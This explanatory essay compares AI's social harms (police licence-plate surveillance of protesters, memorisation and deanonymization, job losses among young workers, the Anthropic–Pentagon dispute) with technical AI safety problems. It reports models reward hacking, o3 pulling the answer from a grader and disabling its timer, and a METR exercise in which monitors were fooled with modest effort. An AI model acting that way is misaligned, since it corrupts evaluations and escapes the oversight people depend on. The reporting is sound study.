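# Social harms of AI and technical AI safety problems: how they differ and how they are weighed

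## How the two sets of problems came to be separated

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two broad kinds of concern. The first is its effect on privacy, jobs, incomes and the balance of power between citizens and the institutions that watch them. The second is that engineers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what their makers want, which could matter a great deal if the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers, companies and governments have mostly treated the two as separate subjects, with separate experts, and have argued about which deserves more attention.

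Flock Safety, an American company, sells police forces cameras that photograph every passing car, read its licence plate and store the record in a database that agencies across the country can search. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, published an analysis of more than 12 million of these searches. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests, and officers had often entered only the word "protest" as the reason. EFF concedes that some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, and a few concerned threats against the protesters, but in most cases the officer named no offence. The searches did not result from a malfunction. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026) describes a training webinar in which a Flock manager showed police how to follow a political march through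 a park on live video from one dashboard.

The other example comes from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grading software had already computed the correct answer to compare with the program's output. o3 wrote a program that searched the running grader for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that the grader needed to measure running time, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR then asked the model ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it answered no each time.

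Later models do this too. In June 2026, METR detected more exploitation of its tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same setup, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests. Its score varied so much depending on how cheating was counted that METR doesn't consider any of the resulting figures a reliable measure of what the model can do, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

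Tracking protesters is a social harm, meaning a harm to people's privacy, freedom, income or access that comes from how someone builds, owns and uses AI, often while it works as its operator intends. o3's trick is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task the measure stands for. This is a technical safety problem, one of the unsolved problems in making an AI system do what its developers intend and in detecting when it does not. The cameras did what their owners wanted and harmed people who had broken no law. o3's cheating didn't serve anyone's purposes or hurt anyone, and METR calls the cheating it saw "relatively benign (if annoying)". Much of the later quarrel depends on how people feel about this difference.

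AI ethics and AI safety are names for research communities. AI ethics studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI in use. AI safety studies accidents, loss of control, dangerous misuse and misalignment (a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want), with an emphasis on advanced systems. The division between the communities does not exactly match the division between social harms and technical problems. For example, AI ethics researchers spend much of their time on errors that engineers did not intend, and AI safety researchers worry about criminals using tools that work correctly.

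### The line drawn in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out a research programme for technical safety and, in passing, defined its scope. They focused on accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They identified five kinds of problem, including reward hacking and the difficulty of supervising a system that does too much for people to check.

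The introduction deals with everything else in half a sentence. The authors "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", and then turn to accidents as another class of problem that also bears on AI's effects on society. Near the end they come back to the neighbouring topics and give each a question:

- Privacy: how can we protect it when machine learning uses sensitive data, such as medical records?
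- Fairness: how can we make sure that systems don't discriminate?
- Security: what can an adversary do to a machine learning system?
- Abuse: how do we stop people from using such systems to attack or harm others?
- Transparency: how can we understand what a complicated system is doing?
- Policy: how do we predict and respond to the economic and social consequences?

Amodei and colleagues call the other research urgent and promising, and expect it to overlap with their own. But they define an accident as a departure from what the designer had in mind, which excludes any harm that the designer wanted or did not mind. A camera network that follows protesters because its owner wants to follow them is therefore outside the subject, however grave the result. They frame even privacy as an engineering question about how to handle sensitive data safely, and leave aside whether anyone should be collecting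 the data at all.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also kept its distance from writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argued that accidents could be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to produce imprecise speculation. In a conversation that August, recorded in Ariel Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Dario Amodei placed the paper in a "middle space" between a scattered engineering literature on failures and the long-range warnings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers from outside machine learning. One of his examples was Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Amodei attributed this partly to training data made up largely of white faces, and so treated it as a failure to cope with unfamiliar input, one of the paper's five problems. A researcher in AI ethics would have called it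 racial bias. Both descriptions are correct, so one of the best examples of the paper's technical problems was also an example of a social harm.

Five years later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) drew a similar boundary in nearly the same words. They "strongly support" research on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but set it aside for reasons of scope. They did count defending models against adversaries, detecting malicious use and searching models for hidden functions as part of safety, whereas the 2016 list had treated security, abuse and transparency as neighbouring fields. Privacy, fairness and policy stayed outside, apart from a few remarks. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that companies may give AI systems goals that run against the public interest, that some firms have had incentives to invade their users' privacy, and that advanced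 machine learning could sharply worsen inequality. They reply that technical problems would remain even if society resolved all of this. They are right, since even a perfectly just society could build a system that cheats on its tests. But people can also use a fully obedient system to do harm, and the paper offers much less on that problem.

### Two communities

The distinction on paper between the two sets of problems mattered more because mostly different people worked on each. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, find some common roots in the ethics of technology, social studies of science and older safety engineering, but the two fields developed separately from the mid-2010s.

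AI ethics grew out of studies of algorithms already in use, and it gained momentum as those algorithms began to cause visible harm that researchers could document. Its two main conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the field's outlook as sociotechnical, meaning that it treats a system as the model together with the people, firms and rules around it. On that view, a biased output usually reflects an unequal society as well as a faulty program. The field therefore favours remedies that go beyond fixing the code, including regulation, accountable institutions and a say for the people affected.

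AI safety began with concern about future machines more intelligent than people. Bostrom argued that such machines could turn out wonderfully or catastrophically, so the work of steering them had to come first. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. Both wrote about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The 2016 paper turned this concern into a set of problems on which engineers could run experiments. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good, gave the concern moral urgency and influenced its direction. Bo and colleagues cite critics who complain that these ties made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

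The two fields also publish in different places. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took the ethics papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, but for safety papers they had to supplement an existing collection by going through the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. People who publish in different places learn different standards of evidence. In a survey of 93 experts by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than experts from other disciplines did. These differences probably help explain why over four fifths of the collaborations Roytburg and Miller counted stayed inside one community.

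For some years the two communities were separate but not very hostile. In 2016 they argued mainly about whether to focus on the short term or the distant future. At that summer's White House symposia on AI, Conn had watched speaker after speaker insist on discussing only short-term issues and then bring up control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about the distant future of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei told his interviewers that he had yet to meet anyone who thought only one of these issues deserved work. By November 2022 the mood had changed. Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing who had just joined OpenAI for a year, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that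 the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and considers the joke exaggerated, but truer than one might wish.

### The letters of 2023

Two open letters brought the dispute to the general public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

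Häggström recounts that a surge of complaints followed. An editorial in *Nature* asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Häggström had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but concluded that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. His conclusion deserves some caution, since he says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety and he made no systematic count. People can also take offence without being told to be quiet. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, but ranked them below the possibility of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence. Someone who has spent a career on discrimination may well hear that as a demotion. Roytburg and Miller, on the other hand, take the broad support for a pause as a sign that the two communities share a distrust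 of unrestrained AI development.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers often sort the two sets of problems by date, calling social harms "near-term" and technical safety "long-term". Häggström proposes dropping the terms. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI had a median about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. Calling something "long-term" is confusing when many experts think it may happen within the decade.

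Researchers already study loss of control in present systems, so one can agree with him without believing the forecasts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher acted in place of an AI model and tried to get past existing monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This is reassuring, but it applies to the models of 2026. Ten years earlier, Amodei had made the related point that many of the extreme scenarios looked to him like reward hacking and similar problems in a much more powerful system. If so, no date separates the practical problem from the futuristic one.

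"Near-term" is also a poor label for social harms, because a harm that starts soon can last a long time. According to 404 Media, Flock claims that more than 4,800 cities use its software, and a surveillance network of that size could outlast the officials who bought it by generations. Wealth inequality also persists across generations, because parents pass their wealth to their children.

### Three positions

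People who decide what to study, fund or regulate fall into roughly three camps. Some put social harms first because these harms are happening now, fall hardest on people with little power, and compete for money and attention with catastrophes that may never come. Others put technical safety first because they think a failure in a sufficiently powerful system might be irreversible and nobody yet knows how to prevent one. Roytburg and Miller report that some engineers also say calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to build into a model. A third group wants to treat the two together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take a modest version of this view, in which the fields work together on shared problems such as transparency and weak governance but the communities need not merge or agree on their values.

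These camps disagree about values, but also about questions that evidence could settle, at least in part. They disagree about how much a documented harm should count against a larger one that nobody has yet seen, and about whether concern about extinction takes attention and money away from social harms or raises interest in both. They also disagree about how often remedies conflict and how often they help each other. For example, a company that watches its users closely may catch dangerous misuse but invade their privacy. Governments have had to write laws and set up agencies without waiting for the answers.

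## Privacy and surveillance

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues asked how to protect privacy when machine learning uses sensitive data. Engineers now have a rigorous but expensive answer that covers only part of the problem. A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict and write more, can repeat private passages from that text. It can also infer facts that a person never disclosed, and it makes scattered records that reveal little separately easy to combine. Surveillance is even harder to address, because the person who wants the information is often the system's legitimate operator.

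### Repeating training data

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that outsiders could recover private text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. They had the model write hundreds of thousands of passages, then checked 1,800 that showed statistical signs of memorisation. Of these, 604 were word-for-word copies of training text, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began copying its training data instead, and they collected more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. Training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

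In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test on Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. They sampled about a million passages from the training data, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage (a token is a word or part of one), and checked whether it wrote the next 50. They counted the output as an exact copy if every token matched, and as an approximate copy if it differed by at most 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models copied some passages, though newer ones copied fewer because Google had changed their design and training. The team could detect no copies from VaultGemma, a small model that Google had trained using a method meant to prevent memorisation.

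A test like this can miss text that a better prompt would extract, as happened with ChatGPT. VaultGemma also has a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on which prompts are tested.

### Differential privacy and its cost

The guarantee is called differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Let D be a dataset that includes a certain person's record, and D′ the same dataset without it. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model with added noise, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if for every such D, D′ and S

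Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, no result becomes more than e^ε times as likely, or as unlikely, because one person's record was there. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference at all. But then nobody's record makes any difference, and the procedure learns nothing.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a customer's record is in a database of patients with some disease. Seeing the output of M can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2.72 for ε = 1. The new odds are then at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23%. The output can also divide the odds by at most the same factor, so the probability cannot fall below about 4%. These limits hold regardless of the insurer's computing power or what else it knows about the customer, provided that the 10% already takes this knowledge into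 account.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The same 10% suspicion can rise to at most 45% at ε = 2, 69% at ε = 3 and 99.7% at ε = 8. A real attacker will usually learn much less, but at ε = 8 the guarantee by itself provides almost no protection.

At each step of normal training, software works out how each example would shift the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), averages these shifts and applies the result. In private training, the software first shrinks any single example's shift that exceeds a fixed limit, so that no one example has much influence. It then adds random noise to the total to hide the influence that remains. The noise harms the model less when it is spread over many examples, so the VaultGemma team used batches of about 518,000 sequences at each of 100,000 steps. They reached ε of at most 2, with an allowance of about one in ten billion for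 the bound to fail.

That figure applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) rather than to a person. Someone whose address appears in one sequence gets the full protection. If the address appears in two, ε in effect doubles to 4, and a 10% suspicion could rise to 86%. Google's team sampled some documents as many as seven times and counted each copy separately.

The cost in quality is large. VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B have about a billion parameters each, and GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion. Sinha and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

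| Model | School science questions (ARC-Easy) | Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B, private | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team says that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates a little how much performance is lost to privacy, since VaultGemma used the data and older recipe of Gemma 2. Some fall in trivia performance is still to be expected, because limiting the influence of each document makes it harder for a model to learn any fact that appears in only a few documents, whether it is a piece of trivia or somebody's home address.

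Developers who cannot afford to train privately from the start can apply the method only to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. This protects the fine-tuning data but not anything the model had already memorised. It also lowers accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that at ε = 3, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, fell from 90% to 75% in sorting news stories by topic. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where blind guessing among three answers scores 33%, it fell from 80% to 46%. Relaxing ε to 8 gave up nearly all of the formal guarantee but recovered only about two points on each test. Larger models may lose less accuracy.

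Differential privacy does not prevent harms that come from a study's general findings. A differentially private study can establish that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer can then raise the premiums of a smoker who did not take part in the study.

### Inferring what nobody disclosed

Language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess attributes such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. It was some 240 times as fast as human investigators and, by the researchers' estimate, cost about a hundredth as much. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn" but never mentions a city. The model infers that the commuter is in Melbourne, where drivers make hook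 turns.

Human annotators who had read the same users' comments supplied the correct answers in this experiment, so the result shows that a model can match a careful reader, but not that it can outdo one. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Even so, matching a careful reader is enough to weaken privacy, because most people were protected by the lack of anyone willing to study their comments. Private training doesn't prevent this, because the model can work from comments that somebody pastes in, without having memorised anything about the commuter. If the guess is wrong, the person it describes may suffer for it without ever learning that anyone made it.

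### Combining scattered records

People have known for decades that a few harmless facts can identify someone. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex uniquely identify 87% of Americans, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. But these methods needed structured data. Identifying a pseudonymous user from ordinary posts took someone hours of reading, which was rarely worth the effort.

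*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that protection still holds. The researchers collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A model condensed each user's posts into a description of the person's career, interests and circumstances. The researchers removed names, account handles and identifying links, then gave the rest to an AI agent, a model that could search the web by itself. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for 86, so 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

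Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were much easier to find than most pseudonymous users, since someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding. They also tried a harder case, interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Among 33 scientists who had talked about past research, the agent identified 9 correctly, named 2 wrongly, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the figures are less certain.

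To measure the models' contribution, the researchers built a second system that worked on fixed collections of profiles instead of the open web. It extracts identifying details from each person's posts, searches for similar profiles, has a model reason about the likeliest candidates, and discards matches below a chosen level of confidence. With that level set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, while an adaptation of the old Netflix method linked 0.1%. Without the reasoning step, the new system linked only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from weighing the evidence about each candidate, which human investigators used to do. The system linked only 2.8% of people across Reddit's film forums, because people who mostly discuss films reveal less about themselves than people who discuss their work.

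There is no good technical remedy. The only reliable protection for structured data was not to release it. A forum cannot withhold its members' posts in the same way, because people use it to read them.

### Accuracy and surveillance

When software searches for a few people among many, most of the people it flags can be innocent even if it is quite accurate by most standards. Suppose a government screens one million people to find 100 who are planning an attack. Its software has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of the real targets, and 99% specificity, meaning that it clears 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 targets, but also 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only about 1% of the roughly 10,100 people flagged are targets, because innocent people outnumber targets ten thousand to one in the population screened. For even half of the flagged people to be targets, specificity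 would have to reach about 99.99%.

The same arithmetic limits how far the Hacker News result generalizes, because all 338 users had a LinkedIn page for the agent to find. An investigator who searches for people without one will get a larger share of false matches, as Lermen and colleagues point out.

False alarms are partly an engineering problem. But even if perfect software flagged exactly the 100 targets and no innocent people, the government would still have collected and analysed records on a million people, and would still have those records afterwards. It could also change its definition of a target from someone planning an attack to someone planning a march. Perfect software would find the marchers just as reliably, leaving them worse off than less accurate software would.

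Flock's licence-plate network, which American police have used to look into protests, is a documented case of this. Police could always write down a plate number or follow a car, but the network lets one officer do more from a desk, and its cameras photograph every passing driver before anyone is under suspicion. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for one woman, and had entered as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family had feared for her safety. Whatever the motive, the search included cameras in states where abortion is legal and whose police had no part in the inquiry. Search logs are good evidence that looking somebody up now takes very little effort. They record what officers looked for but not what came of it, so they are poor evidence of how many crimes the network helps to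 solve.

Computers can easily search license plate numbers, but conversations used to require a person to listen to or read them. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* observes that an intelligence agency has a limited number of linguists and analysts, so it must choose whom to watch. This shortage protected many people, including some who had no legal protection. Language models can do much of that reading, and in 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers had a dispute over whether they should.

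### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

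In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, who had led the 2016 paper on accidents and was now Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in a series of emails. Anthropic's first reason for the surveillance restriction was that AI changes what the government can do with information about Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address", a social harm that a perfectly obedient model would make worse. The second was that Claude might gather more about them than its user intended, which is a technical safety problem. On autonomous weapons, the main worry was that Claude was not reliable enough when mistakes could be so grave.

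Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to address sabotage by adversaries. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*.

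The government argues that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the voters, and that the armed forces need Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, says a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but can't become part of military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". This worry had some basis. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon telephone for permission when it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

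But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic did not have much of a veto. The argument explains why the Pentagon would drop Anthropic, but not why it would forbid its contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work.

It is also unclear what the two sides were fighting over. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, a contract for lawful uses already excludes it, and Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) asks why anyone would then resist an explicit exception. The Pentagon may have objected to a vendor setting any terms at all. It may also be that mass surveillance is not always unlawful.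 American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. If an agency may lawfully acquire each record, and a model can combine them for a few dollars per person, the agency may be able to build a detailed picture of millions of people without doing anything a court has forbidden. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, drew attention to this combination of broad government data collection and AI tools.

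Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment when it set out to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company due process. There was little evidence of a real security fear. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has deployed it. The day after the Pentagon formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". The government's lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them like hardware, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its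 suppliers. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose the kind of risk that the law allows blacklisting for (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,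 which was still listed as ongoing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

Neither court decided how much the government may use AI to surveil Americans. EFF, which backed Anthropic in both cases, considers this the larger failure. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF welcomes Lin's decision but objects to letting a few powerful people settle the public's privacy in closed contract negotiations. It wants Congress to write the limits into law. EFF and the Pentagon's supporters both think a company's terms of service are the wrong place to settle the matter, but they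 differ over what should happen while Congress does nothing. EFF would rather have a company's refusal than no limit at all. However, a refusal offers weak protection when a competitor can sign within hours and the company cannot check whether its customer keeps to the terms.

Anthropic's restriction and the Pentagon's assurances would protect only Americans, even if they held. Irion points out in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that this leaves the rest of the world as a legitimate target of surveillance.

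## Inequality in work, income and access

AI can make people worse off by taking over tasks they were paid to do and by moving income from workers to the owners of machines, software and data centres. Capable AI also reaches some people, firms and countries years after others, or not at all. These harms can occur without a malfunction. They are also harder to document than a police search, because no database records the jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

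### How automation affects wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the task model of automation, which they explain in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, some of which machines can do and some of which only people can. Automating a task moves it from people to machines.

In a simplified version of the model, let I be the fraction of tasks that machines do, let Y be the economy's total output, and suppose that firms spend the same amount on every task. Then

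total wages = (1 − I) × Y

Automation expands the range of tasks that machines do, so workers receive a smaller share of output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But firms automate to save money, and the savings raise output, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. Total wages rise only if output grows enough to make up for labour's smaller share.

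Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of it. Machines then take over some of their tasks, output rises to 110, and labour's share falls to 54%. Total wages fall from 60 to 59.4, while the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 50.6. With labour's share at 54%, output would have to reach about 111 to keep total wages at 60.

The effect on wages also depends on how much cheaper the machines are than workers. If the amounts of labour and capital stay fixed, output grows by 10% in this example only if machines do the newly automated tasks for about a fifth of what workers cost. Total wages break even when the machines cost about a sixth as much. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still displaces the worker but adds almost nothing to output, so it hurts wages more than a much cheaper machine that takes over the same tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines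 with only a slight cost advantage "so-so technologies". The thresholds depend on the model's simplifications, and workers do better if cheap machines attract new investment.

New kinds of work also appear. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. New tasks raise labour's share again, which is one reason two centuries of automation have not abolished work. But the model does not guarantee that new tasks appear as fast as old ones disappear, and a sufficiently general AI might do the new ones too.

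Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Even if total wages rise, workers whose tasks have been automated may earn less for the rest of their careers. A shift of income from wages to capital would matter less if everyone owned some capital, but in the United States the richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of household-held shares and the poorer half own about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve.

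Economists don't yet know which effect of AI is larger. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, calls the net effect uncertain. Firms have not used AI for long and most still use it modestly, and the report adds that some employers cite AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons. Some evidence of a productivity effect predates the current generation of models. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI, though employment fell where they used it for administrative processes. However, a growing firm may be taking business from competitors, whose workers then lose out.

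### Young workers and the first job

The most detailed evidence on displacement comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly help with, and divided them into five groups.

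They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. More experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

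Employers seem to have opened this gap by hiring fewer people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not quit or lose their jobs more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, and found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand whole tasks to the model. It did not fall in the same way where users mainly work alongside the model. Base pay hardly changed, although the pay data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in some of these jobs.

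The authors describe their results as early indicators and say they do not estimate AI's causal effect. They are right to be cautious, because ChatGPT appeared eight months after American interest rates began to rise, while employers were still adjusting to the pandemic. The jobs that language models can help with also tend to be jobs that graduates do, often from home, so anything that hurt young graduates or remote workers after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the AI diagnosis is flawed for similar reasons, and point to interest rates.

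Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations on firms with records going back to 2018. They compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other differences between the occupations:

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
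| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and may suit factories and building sites better than offices. Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and after all three adjustments chance could plausibly account for what is left. But adjusting for education may not be appropriate, because language models are good at the sort of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. If graduates are losing out because of AI, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The data can't settle this, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves little to compare.

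The pandemic explanation is weaker than it first appears. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then fell back, but they had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years afterwards. The 19% is not a national figure, however, because it comes from ADP's clients, which are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero.

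French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer permanent contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not clearly differ from that at other firms. Young people who can't get a permanent contract may also find temporary work, which the 75,000 figure would miss. The French data also have the same difficulty with remote work, since jobs people can do from home are easier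 to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out.
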